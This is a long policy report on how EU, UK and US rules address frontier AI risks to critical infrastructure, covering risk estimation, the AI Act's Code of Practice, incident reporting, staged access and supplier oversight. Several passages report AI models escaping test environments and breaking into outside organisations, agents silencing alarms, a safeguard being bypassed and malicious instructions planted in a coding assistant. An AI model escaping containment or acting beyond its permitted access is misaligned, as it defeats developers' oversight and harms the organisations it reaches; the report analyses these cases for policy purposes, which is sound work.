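The pass marks in these tests don't depend on how likely each failure is, but that likelihood matters when deciding how much to spend on prevention. Breeden's letter shows that the Bank is studying the range and distribution of possible economic outcomes from AI, which is closer to forecasting. Economists have decades of market data for that work, but there is no comparable record of attacks on power grids by people using frontier models.

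The worst case in the Bank's scenarios has three conditions: models improve quickly, attackers get them soon, and firms adapt slowly. Its probability is hard to estimate because it depends on how closely these conditions are related. If each has a 30% chance, the probability of all three is 2.7% when they are independent and 30% when they always occur together. They are probably related, since a sudden leap in capability would also give firms less time to adapt, but there is no good way to measure how closely.

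Quantitative risk modelling estimates risk by breaking an event into steps that are easier to judge. For example, an analyst might estimate that a grid operator faces 20 serious attacks a year, that 10% get into the office network, that 20% of those reach the control network, and that 5% of those cause a major outage. Multiplying these figures gives 0.02 major outages a year, or one every 50 years.

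The result looks more precise than it is. If each of the four figures could be three times too high or too low, and all erred in the same direction, the true rate could be anything from one outage in about 4,000 years to more than one a year. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and a more reasonable range is one outage in 450 years to one in about six. But the errors may well be correlated, because experts who underestimate AI progress will probably underestimate every step.

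Nuclear engineers had a similar argument in the 1970s. A 1975 study led by Norman Rasmussen for the American nuclear regulator estimated the chance of reactor accidents by combining equipment failure rates with staff error rates. A review group chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis supported the method in 1978 but concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. Engineers kept using the method, partly because it helps them find the weakest point in a design even when the estimate of the overall chance of an accident is unreliable.

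The same argument is weaker when applied to attackers. In the grid example, a new barrier that halves the chance of reaching the control network also halves the estimated number of outages, whatever the other figures are. But an attacker, unlike a valve, can look for a way around the barrier, so the real benefit may be smaller. Success rates from a cyber range don't solve this problem, because the range's defences are fixed.

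Some of the other figures are much easier to get. Suppliers can count how often their models stop working, and an operator can measure how often its engineers catch planted errors and how long they take to isolate them. These figures go out of date when the supplier changes the model or experienced staff leave, so the operator has to keep collecting them.

Even a wide range can sometimes settle a decision. Suppose preparing the cut-off in advance costs $200,000 a year and a major outage costs $50 million. The cut-off pays for itself if it lowers the annual chance of an outage by at least 0.4 percentage points. If outages are expected once every six years, it has to prevent only about one in 40. If they are expected once every 50 years, it has to prevent one in five, which good drills might show to be realistic. If they are expected once every 450 years, the annual chance is only about 0.2%,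 so the cut-off can't pay for itself even if it prevents every outage.

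## Rules for the companies that develop models

An operator can test an AI assistant and limit what it may do, but only the developer can retrain the model, decide who may use it, or withdraw it from everyone. The EU has the most detailed rules on how developers should make those decisions.

### Which models the EU rules cover

The AI Act reserves its strictest model rules for general-purpose models that it classes as having "systemic risk". A model qualifies if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. According to the law firm Steptoe, the Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Under Article 51, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, the European Commission can also designate a model that has equivalent capabilities or impact. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from its Scientific Panel, a group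 of 60 independent experts.

The compute threshold is easy to apply because a developer knows roughly how much computing a training run will need before it starts. But it is a poor measure of the danger to infrastructure, since a small, cheap model could be running in every pumping station in a country. Designation partly fills this gap because Annex XIII of the Act requires the Commission to consider a model's reach. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once it has 10,000 registered business users there. This is still a rough measure, because it counts businesses of every kind and the EU's grid operators alone are too few to reach the threshold.

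Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* reproduces the duties that apply once a model is classified as posing systemic risk. Developers must test their models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, whether these come from developing, selling or using the model. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Recital 110, which gives examples of disrupted critical sectors, helps lawyers interpret these duties but imposes none.

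### The Code of Practice, step by step

The Act leaves it to a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, to explain how to assess a systemic risk. The safety and security chapter is by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), and OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the code. According to Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, which reproduces the law as amended in July 2026, a developer that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard has to show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

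The full process has four steps, and a developer must complete it before putting a model on the market. For a new model that is unusually good at finding flaws in industrial controllers, it might go like this:

1. The developer identifies the systemic risks and writes scenarios for them, such as criminals using the model to stop pumps at many utilities.
2. It analyses each risk, using evidence such as incident records and cyber ranges, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.
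3. It decides whether the risks are acceptable by comparing the model with tiers that it has defined, leaving a safety margin.
4. If they aren't acceptable, it adds safeguards, such as blocking some requests or admitting only vetted users, and goes back to the first step.

The third step is the weakest because the developer sets the standard its own model must meet. The tiers have to be measurable, and at least one must be above the model's capabilities. But the estimate behind the decision can be as vague as "moderate", so two developers could assess equally dangerous models and reach opposite conclusions.

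The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, can challenge a lenient pass mark because the developer must send it a report justifying the decision. But the report is due only by the day of release, and the Office may let a developer send an interim version first and the rest up to 15 business days later, so an operator could be using the model before any official has read the full argument for its safety.

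The Code also requires developers to plan for model theft, at a minimum by insiders and by a criminal group roughly equal to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. A hostile state like the one in the ESRB's worst scenario could spend far more, and each developer has to judge for itself whether to expect such an attacker.

### Risks the Code names and risks it leaves to the developer

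Every developer that signs the Code must assess four risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear** attacks or accidents that the model makes easier or worse.
- **Loss of control**, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence**, which explicitly includes large, sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation** of large groups or of people who make important decisions.

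Cyber offence covers the first route to harm, in which people use a model to attack. Loss of control covers part of the second. It clearly includes an agent that resists being switched off, but it may not include one that silences alarms to clear its backlog and stops when told to. The list doesn't include dependence on a model that then becomes unavailable.

For risks outside the four, the developer starts from five broad types of risk: those to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The examples it must draw on include major accidents and risks to "critical sectors or infrastructure". It then considers the possible sources of each risk. Samwald and colleagues list several that matter for infrastructure, including a model's access to physical systems, its number of business users, the level of human oversight and conflicts with other AI models.

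This sounds broad enough to include dependence, but a risk must also have three essential characteristics taken from the Act: it must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. If the model that sorts scans for hundreds of hospitals were unavailable for three weeks, the impact would be large and widespread. But losing an older model would leave the same gap, so the developer could argue that the risk isn't specific to advanced capabilities. An official could reply that the hospitals stopped training people to sort scans only because the model was so good. The Code doesn't settle this disagreement.

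### When a developer has to report an incident

The Code's deadlines are shortest for infrastructure.

| What the model directly or indirectly led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

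A developer must also report if it has good reason to suspect that its model was involved. It then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

The reporting period starts only when the developer learns that its model was involved. Anthropic didn't discover the January 2026 intrusion until August, so even a report sent within five days of the discovery would have arrived about seven months after the intrusion.

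The word "irreversible" could matter even more, because engineers usually restore power or water eventually. On a strict reading, a three-day blackout might not fall under the two-day rule. The five-day rule would probably apply instead if attackers caused the blackout, but if a model's bad advice caused it and nobody was hurt, the developer might not have to report it.

Small, related incidents can also go unreported. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of the EU's rules with California's that found no duty to report near misses and no mechanism for adding up incidents that each fall below the reporting threshold. If a model gave five water companies slightly wrong chemical doses in one week, each error might fall below the threshold, although together they would be strong evidence of a shared cause. The Code does ask developers to include data on near misses when they report a serious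 incident.

Some developers may also fail to file required reports. Soares (2026) writes in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that Brussels has acknowledged one such failure by OpenAI, whose models left a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a public source of software packages. OpenAI did not file the report that the Act required.

### The Commission's powers and its first cases

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, the AI Office can now demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it and require a developer to reduce a risk. In serious cases, it can ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

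The EU AI Office prefers to begin with what the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" and to use its formal powers if those fail. Its capacity is limited. Before the powers took effect, about 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández of the news service Agence Europe. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone.

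The first test of these powers concerns the models that broke into outside organisations during hacking exercises. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, cites a Euronews report that the AI Office found the documents volunteered by OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information. The Commission's requests to developers cover outside evaluation, the monitoring of use, and security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

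On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) adds in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the investigations could open in December or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. The Commission has not found that either company broke the law.

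### Do the rules reach a model under test?

The companies may have a good defence. Article 2(8), quoted in Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers*, excludes "any research, testing or development activity" that comes before a model goes on the market or into service. The intrusions happened during tests, and a research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, thinks the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He considers it a stretch to treat an agent's escape as the developer putting it into service.

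An anonymous Commission official told Euronews that the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory. But it told Soares that developers' duties run from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement, which seems to leave no testing phase outside the Act.

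Whether the exemption applies may depend on which model was tested. Samwald and colleagues generally count versions with few or no safeguards as part of the same model, so if a developer removes the safeguards from a model it already sells and tests that version, it is testing a model on the market, and the case for the exemption looks weak. The case is much stronger for a separate research model. Even then, Apollo Research argues that releasing a system inside the company can bring it under the Act, so a research model that staff used for their daily work might lose the exemption.

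The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, as the law firm CMS points out in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*. That limit may not help the Commission much, because Anthropic believed it was running its tests without an internet connection and would deny that it had chosen real-world conditions.

If the companies are right, the EU has the least control over the most capable models, which developers test for months before release and may never release. Under the Commission's broader position, a developer could be fined for an accident during tests that the Act requires, and might therefore test less. The narrower position avoids most of that problem because a developer that contains its tests would not be fined.

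On the wording alone, the companies seem to have the better argument about the tests. The Commission has a stronger case if it asks how the companies assessed the models they were already selling, and whether they took the escapes into account. Victims may have other remedies. Bot Mutiny reports that a legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law over the Hugging Face breach, and that OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

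### California, New York and Washington

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to assess and reduce catastrophic risks, report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. Developers must review their assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model, but CMS notes that the act doesn't prohibit releasing one with catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar but has a shorter reporting deadline.

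| | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute that brings a model under the rules | 10²⁵ operations, or designation | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| First report of an incident | 2 to 15 days, under the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
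| Start | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The fines in California and the EU differ so much that they could change a developer's decision. A company that expects a new model to earn $10 million a week would lose more from a one-day delay in its release than from California's maximum fine for one violation. If the same company had worldwide turnover of €20 billion, the EU could fine it up to €600 million.

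California's definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out most infrastructure failures. It requires a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve certain kinds of conduct, such as a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. A model outage that stopped card payments for three days would fall outside the definition. The Hugging Face breach probably would too, since a loss of control is reportable under the law only if it causes death or injury.

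The federal government has relied on executive orders and existing powers. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, so the two state laws may not survive unchanged. The administration changed its approach to developers after Mythos. The Stimson Center reports that an executive order of 2 June 2026 called for an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" to coordinate screening of selected frontier models for up to 30 days before release. Anthropic released Fable 5 a week later, too soon for a full 30-day screening under the order.

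The government then used export controls to stop the model after its release. In the autumn, the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers. Bot Mutiny cites an Axios report that the agency demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents on 14 October. Developers in the United States therefore face federal pressure but can't look up in advance which test results would lead officials to block a model.

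### Releasing a model to defenders first

Staged access is one of the safeguards in the Code, and Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the best-known example. American Action Forum's *The Mythos Breakthrough* counts 11 partner organisations and 40 others that build or maintain critical software. They include Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Microsoft, Google and Cisco. Organisations like these are a sensible choice for a small group, because one fix by Microsoft can protect millions of machines, including those in hospitals and water companies.

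The programme leaves out software that few others use. If the maker of a pump controller isn't in the group, the companies with access to the model might never examine it. Critics cited by the American Action Forum object that the programme concentrated the capability in a few mostly American companies and left everyone else's systems exposed.

Earlier in 2026, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Claude after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use it without limits. The White House then had to develop guidance that could let them use Mythos. It was unclear whether the EU's AI Office had any access to Mythos, although it would have to assess the model if Anthropic sold it in the EU.

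OpenAI also has a restricted-access programme, Daybreak, which gives more organisations access if OpenAI chooses different partners. But a small water company may lack the staff to use either developer's model, so it could still depend on its vendors.

The head start from Glasswing lasted only about two months, from the first restricted release until Anthropic publicly released a model of the same class, Fable 5. At 30 fixes a week, the engineers in the earlier backlog example would have repaired about a quarter of the 1,000 flaws in that time.

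When a request to Fable 5 touched on cyberattacks, biology or chemistry, a safeguard passed it to an older model, Opus 4.8, and notified the user. The same safeguard covered distillation (training a smaller model on a larger one's answers), but at first users were not told about these switches. The Stimson Center reports that Anthropic apologised and made them visible on 11 June.

Anthropic could offer the model widely only as long as users couldn't bypass the safeguard. After Amazon's researchers bypassed it, Glasswing's defenders also lost access to Mythos 5 because of the government's response, even though the weakness was in the public version.

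### Removing skills from a model anyone can download

A safeguard that is separate from the model doesn't work for a model with open weights, because people who download the model can run it without the safeguard. The developer has to change the model itself.

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model scored 33%, so the filtering removed only about a sixth of the new model's gain.

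A developer can delete every hacking manual from the training data and still produce a model that can hack well, likely because hacking draws on general programming skill. Removing that skill would probably also make the model worse at repairing software.

The cut may also be temporary, because anyone with the weights can train the model further on the missing material, which costs far less than building a new model. Moonshot published the weights in early November. The Commission could still order a company to stop offering such a model in the EU, but no authority can recall any copies that criminals have already downloaded.

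Filtering may still be worthwhile. It could deter an unskilled criminal who can't retrain a model, and it delays misuse a little. It is much less useful against the skilled groups most likely to attack a power grid.

### Can rules about models capture a risk that depends on their use?

The case for regulating the model is that its capabilities are fixed in training and passed on to every product built on it. As Schwab and colleagues point out, nobody can see the full range of those capabilities from a single application. An inspector who examines a hospital's scan-sorting tool won't learn that the model inside it can also break into a network.

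The same model can be harmless in one control room and dangerous in another, depending on what the operator lets it do, so the developer knows only some of the facts that determine the harm.

| What the regulator needs to know | Who is best placed to find out |
|---|---|
| How well the model can attack a network | The developer |
| How often it cheats on ordinary tasks | The developer in tests, the operator in the real job |
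| How many operators use it | The developer for direct customers, vendors for the rest |
| Which equipment it can control | The operator |
| How long the service can run without it | The operator |
| Whether several operators plan to use the same backup | A regulator that sees all their plans |

Samwald and colleagues ask developers to consider many of these facts, including the number of users and the model's access to critical infrastructure, but accept that a developer can describe how its model fits into other systems only as far as it knows. If three vendors sell hospitals products based on model M, its developer may know about the vendors but not the hospitals. If the weights are public, it may not know about the vendors either.

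In terms of the earlier formula, developers can provide evidence about part of *p*, the chance that an operator fails. They have much less information about β, the share of failures with a common cause, and almost none about how long a failure would last.

Developers could still do a lot to limit a shared failure. A developer could send an update to one of the five water companies first, wait a few days and then send it to the others. It could keep the old version running for operators that haven't finished testing the new one, and give them notice before withdrawing it. None of the Code's eight examples of safety measures concerns keeping a service running when a model changes or becomes unavailable. This gap is fairly easy to fill, because these steps don't require the developer to know how water systems work.

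The Commission's strongest remedy, having a model withdrawn, could cause the failure that operators fear. If it had a widely used model withdrawn overnight because of its attack capabilities, every operator that relied on the model would lose it at once. Officials would need to know about that dependence before they acted, but the AI Act's rules for developers don't give them a reliable way to find out.

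Governments elsewhere have focused mostly on how AI is used. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules of 20 jurisdictions outside the United States and China and found that only the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models. The political analyst Anton Leicht, whom they cite, argues that countries without a frontier developer should concentrate on deployment, since they have little power over American companies. Schwab and colleagues reply that duties at one stage can't simply replace duties at the other. They seem right about infrastructure, because a water company can't measure a frontier model's attack capabilities by itself, and the model's developer can't keep the company's staff in practice at manual dosing.

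### Binding duties, or money for repairs?

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *After Mythos* argues that decisions about dangerous models shouldn't rest on a developer's judgement alone. The advocacy group praises Anthropic for withholding Mythos but points out that little would have forced another company to do the same. It cites an allegation that OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex a "high" cybersecurity risk under its own policy and then released it without some of the safeguards that critics said the rating required.

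The group wants independent experts to examine such models before release. Each developer would submit a safety case, a structured argument like those used in aviation and energy. It would include a safety claim, the evidence for it, and the remaining assumptions and uncertainties. For a grid assistant, the claim might be that it can't open a switch without human approval. The evidence could be tests in a simulator, and one assumption might be that nobody has given the assistant an administrator's password. An operator can check that assumption, so publishing safety cases could partly fill the gap between model and deployment in the current rules.

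Americans for Responsible Innovation concedes that safety cases can't stop capabilities from spreading through published research or unauthorised distillation. Safety cases would also need evaluators, and Schwab and colleagues found that almost every official evaluation body in their sample lacked the power to act on its results.

The Stimson Center fears that control over models will concentrate power in a few companies and government agencies. It points out that the White House acted against Fable 5 after a public clash with Anthropic over military use, and warns that officials could use safety powers to punish a company they dislike. Private control raises a similar problem. When Anthropic secretly switched users to an older model, they couldn't tell that they were getting weaker answers. The center also thinks restrictions divert money and attention from repairing infrastructure.

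The concern about power is better supported than the claim about diverted money. The proposed cut to CISA's budget coincided with the new restrictions, but there is no evidence that the restrictions caused it. Evaluating a few frontier models a year should cost far less than replacing old controllers, and a government could afford both.

The two positions also conflict less than they appear to. Most of the Stimson Center's objections are to limits on who may use a model. They don't apply to requiring companies to test their models, publish the results and report incidents, which would give outsiders more information about what the companies are doing. Pre-release review is harder to reconcile with the Center's argument, because any official who can approve a model can also refuse it for political reasons.

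A clear law could reduce that danger compared with the improvised controls of June 2026. It could state what evidence justifies withdrawing a model, let the developer appeal, and require a plan for operators that depend on the model.

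## Rules for infrastructure operators and their suppliers

Rules for operators require a bank, utility or hospital to keep its service running, or restore it quickly, whatever fails. An inspector can apply such a rule without knowing how dangerous a model is. For example, if the last planner who can schedule a grid's maintenance by hand retires, the grid operator has to replace that skill even if its AI assistant has never made a mistake.

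Operators can't fix some problems themselves. A bank can ask its cloud supplier for proof that the backups work, but it can't make a huge supplier redesign its systems. The EU and Britain therefore directly supervise some companies that supply financial firms. British law calls these suppliers critical third parties.

### Supervising suppliers in the EU

DORA, the EU law that requires the register of technology contracts, puts the first duties on financial firms. They must test their systems, prepare to recover from failures, and plan how to leave any supplier that supports an important function.

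The EU's three financial supervisory authorities then choose the suppliers that need direct oversight. Under Article 31, they consider how badly a large failure at the supplier would affect financial services, how important its customers are, whether those customers use it for important functions, and how hard it would be to replace. A supplier can object before they decide, and one they haven't chosen can volunteer for oversight.

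One of the three authorities becomes the supplier's lead overseer. It can demand documents, inspect premises and recommend changes, for example to security or to the use of subcontractors. The supplier has 60 days to accept the recommendations or explain why it won't, and the overseer can make a refusal public.

The penalties are weaker than these powers suggest. The overseer can charge a supplier up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is at most about €550,000 a day, or €100 million in all. But the charge applies to withholding information or obstructing an inspection, not to rejecting a recommendation. As a last resort, national supervisors can order banks to suspend their use of the service, but this would cause the loss of service that the law is meant to prevent.

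The first EU list, from November 2025, named 19 suppliers. They included Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, as well as telecoms companies, data centre owners and consultancies. None was a specialist AI developer, though officials expect that to change.

### Britain's first four

In Britain, the Treasury chooses which suppliers the financial regulators oversee, generally on the regulators' advice. The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*. They cover the British or European subsidiaries of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. The FCA, the Bank of England and the Bank's supervisory arm, the Prudential Regulation Authority, oversee them jointly.

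A designated supplier must manage the risks to its critical services and keep regulators and customers informed during a major incident. The detailed rules also require it to map what those services depend on, control the risks of changing its systems, and prepare for the end of a service. The last two duties are much like what operators need from AI developers, such as staged updates and notice before a model is withdrawn. But none of the first four designated companies specialises in AI models.

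The regulators can order a supplier to do or stop doing something, criticise it publicly, and restrict or ban its services to financial firms. They can't fine it. A ban is a poor threat against a company like Microsoft, because so many firms would lose a service they need.

Suppose a bank screens payments with an AI model that runs on a cloud service, and regulators supervise the cloud company but not the model's developer. If a data centre floods, regulators can examine whether the cloud company had prepared well enough. If the developer has to withdraw the model, the bank can't screen payments even though the cloud company's servers are still running. Regulators could ask the cloud company how it plans for the loss of a model it resells, but they couldn't hold the developer to the same rules. If the US government ordered the withdrawal, neither company could overturn the order.

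Google is a partial exception because it both develops frontier models and runs a designated cloud. A bank that uses Gemini through Google Cloud may therefore be better protected than one that buys a model directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

Supervision could also increase concentration if banks treat designation as an endorsement and move to the designated suppliers. The FCA stresses that designation isn't authorisation, that the oversight covers only the resilience of services to British financial firms, and that each firm remains responsible for its own suppliers. A bank's managers may still find it easier to defend choosing Microsoft than choosing a smaller rival.

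Direct supervision mainly addresses the loss of a service, but it also makes shared suppliers harder to attack. Suppliers pay for testing and reports, and the authorities need staff who understand very large computer systems. British and EU officials have agreed to share information, which should save suppliers some duplicated work.

On 15 May 2026, the UK's FCA, Bank of England and Treasury issued a joint statement on frontier AI and cyber resilience. They judged that current models already outperform skilled practitioners at cyber work, and do it faster and more cheaply. They asked boards to learn about the risks and to consider the danger from systems that vendors no longer support. They also said firms should be able to fix many flaws quickly, keep track of open-source components and recover from an attack.

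This advice introduced no new expectations, and nearly all of it concerns attackers. It encourages firms to consider AI-enabled defences that work at the speed of an AI-driven attack. A firm that adopts them is better protected but acquires another model that it could lose. The authorities didn't ask firms to plan specifically for that loss, although the general rules on resilience would cover it.

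### Power, water and health

Two EU directives set the main duties outside finance. NIS2, the directive on cybersecurity, covers sectors including energy, transport, health and water. It divides organisations into "essential" and "important" entities, and both must secure their supply chains, keep backups and plan for a crisis. National authorities can inspect an essential entity at any time and fine it up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. They generally act against an important entity only when they have evidence of a problem.

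The Critical Entities Resilience Directive covers other threats to a service, such as floods and sabotage. National governments had until 17 July 2026 to identify their critical entities. They had to consider how many people use a service, which other sectors depend on it and whether there are alternatives. Once identified, each entity has nine months to assess its risks, so many operators won't finish their first assessment until 2027.

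Under either directive, an operator should find out if it can't run its pumps without a particular model. But neither directive creates a lead overseer for suppliers that many utilities share. NIS2 covers cloud companies as operators but doesn't list AI developers as a category. EU and national officials can study a critical supply chain together, but the study alone doesn't oblige a supplier to change anything.

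NIS2 also leaves out most organisations with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover. A small water company with nobody watching its network at night may therefore have no duties under it. Compliance would be expensive for companies this small, so governments might do better to provide them with shared engineers and security services than to extend the rules to them.

### When an AI system is a safety component

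The EU's AI Act adds duties that depend on what an AI system does. A system is "high-risk" if it is a safety component used to manage road traffic, run critical digital infrastructure, or supply water, gas, heating or electricity. Its provider must test and document it, and design it so that people can oversee it. The operator must assign trained staff to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if it becomes dangerous. EU lawmakers postponed the start of these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

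The term "safety component" could exclude some of the most important systems. Recital 55 describes components that protect people or equipment but that the infrastructure can function without, such as a water pressure monitor. On that reading, a model that sets the chemical dose in drinking water might not qualify, because the service depends on it. But Article 3 includes any component whose failure would endanger health or property, which fits the dosing model well. An article carries more legal weight than a recital, so the broader reading seems better, but a vendor could dispute it.

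The recital also excludes tools used solely for cybersecurity. An AI security agent could therefore fall outside the class even if it had as much control over an operator's machines as CrowdStrike's software did.

These duties mainly address agents that act beyond their task and models that give bad advice. They do little about the sudden loss of a model. The main cost is for testing and paperwork, and a vendor with only a few small customers may stop offering the system rather than pay for them.

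### Guidance for control rooms

In December 2025, cyber agencies from the United States, Australia and five allied countries published advice for operators, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The agencies ask operators to decide first whether a task needs AI, then to test the system, keep people in charge and make sure it fails safely. They also advise against using large language models to make safety decisions.

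The agencies suggest sending data out of the control network to the AI system without giving that system a permanent way in. A water company could copy its sensor readings to a model every minute, and the model could recommend a dose but couldn't change it. This limits the damage if an attacker takes over the model or an agent misunderstands its task. It also slows the company down, because a person has to enter the change. The agencies also warn that staff may lose their manual skills, which the one-way connection doesn't prevent.

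The guidance is voluntary. In *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published in November 2026, the OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, calls for more government action. The group held four roundtables with nearly 70 people from infrastructure sectors, government and cybersecurity, and drew up 18 recommendations for Congress and the administration. It wants resilient operations to become a central aim of American AI security policy, alongside stronger basic security and AI-enabled defences designed for industrial equipment. The recommendations are useful evidence of what practitioners outside finance want, although security companies would gain from much of the resulting spending.

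An earlier American framework, published by the Department of Homeland Security in November 2024, tried to divide responsibility through voluntary roles for cloud suppliers, AI developers, operators, civil society and public bodies. It covered attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures of design or implementation, so it came close to including all three routes to harm.

The framework lost its political backing within ten weeks. President Trump rescinded the 2023 AI order behind it on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That order had also required federal agencies to assess AI risks in each infrastructure sector every year. The GAO, which audits the government for Congress, reviewed the first 17 assessments and found that none measured both the likelihood and severity of harm. The agency tasks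 that the Congressional Research Service lists from Trump's June 2026 order don't include yearly assessments of each sector.

### Is AI itself critical infrastructure?

The US government recognises 16 critical infrastructure sectors. In August 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Invisible Backbone* called on the president to add AI to the list, defined to include models, data centres, specialised chips and the platforms that deliver AI to customers.

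Designating AI as a critical infrastructure sector would give it a lead federal agency, bring AI companies under the law on reporting cyber incidents, and help officials identify the companies whose failure would do the most damage. It would also give companies access to federal incident response, security software and threat intelligence, often free of charge, according to CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*.

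The advocacy group bases its case on a four-part test that CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, proposed in 2021. The table lists the group's arguments alongside some reasons to doubt them.

| CISA's test | The case for AI | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The assets share a common function | Developers, data centres and chip makers all produce AI services | Many of the same companies serve other industries too |
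| Losing them would be debilitating | Government, banks and energy companies already use AI | Much of the evidence measures use, not dependence |
| Existing rules leave a gap | No agency manages poisoned training data, stolen models and concentration together | The information technology sector already covers some of the companies |
| Coordination would help | No company can hold off a hostile state alone | The existing sectors coordinate unevenly |

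The second test is the hardest to judge. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites a survey in which 64% of federal employees used AI daily or several times a week, but an employee who drafts letters with a chatbot can still write them without it. Most customers who lost Fable 5 also had a substitute.

In July 2025, an attacker inserted malicious instructions into Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant that programmers had installed 964,000 times. The instructions failed to run only because the attacker had made a syntax error. The case shows how one compromised AI product can reach many organisations, though it doesn't show that any of them would have stopped supplying an essential service.

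The industry's physical infrastructure is also exposed, as Iran's attack on Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026 showed. Data centres can themselves endanger the grid. If a cluster of them disconnects itself during a disturbance, the sudden loss of a huge load can destabilise the grid across a whole region.

In 2024, President Biden declined to designate two other candidates, space systems and the bioeconomy, as critical infrastructure sectors. Officials said space was already so much a part of other sectors that a separate sector didn't make sense. That reasoning seems to apply even more strongly to AI, which nearly every sector uses. Americans for Responsible Innovation replies that space already had regulators for its main functions, while nobody has comparable authority over AI.

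Matt Hayden, a former Department of Homeland Security official who worked on infrastructure risk, told CyberScoop that choosing a lead agency would set departments fighting over the role, since Commerce and Treasury have been prominent in AI policy. Bob Kolasky, who once ran CISA's risk centre, said the 16 existing sectors are "all over the place" in how they function, so copying their structure may not achieve much. A few years earlier, the Mercatus Center, a research centre generally sceptical of regulation, had called the whole policy a "rickety construction" with unclear boundaries. Hayden and Kolasky nevertheless expect the leading AI companies to come under the policy in some form.

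Unlike the advocates, CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, considers AI a product of critical infrastructure, according to GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*. But he said the things that make it work, such as data centres and communications, are "probably critical". He wants to focus on the assets whose loss would do the most harm instead of labelling whole industries critical. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) also focuses on data centres and warns that interruptions there could put vital national functions at risk.

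Protecting data centres would help against floods, power cuts and missiles, but it wouldn't have helped Anthropic's customers in June 2026, when the model was unavailable even though the data centres were working. Andersen's approach could cover such a case if officials treated a widely used model as an asset separate from the data centres that run it.

The administration has created a way to include AI companies without adding a new sector. Under ANCHOR-CI, a programme the Department of Homeland Security introduced in July 2026, CISA's director can add individual companies to existing sectors and call urgent meetings about new threats. This would avoid some of the argument over which agency leads. Andersen had already said that working relationships should matter more than formal lead-agency titles (CyberScoop, *CISA official advises agencies not to get too hung up*, March).

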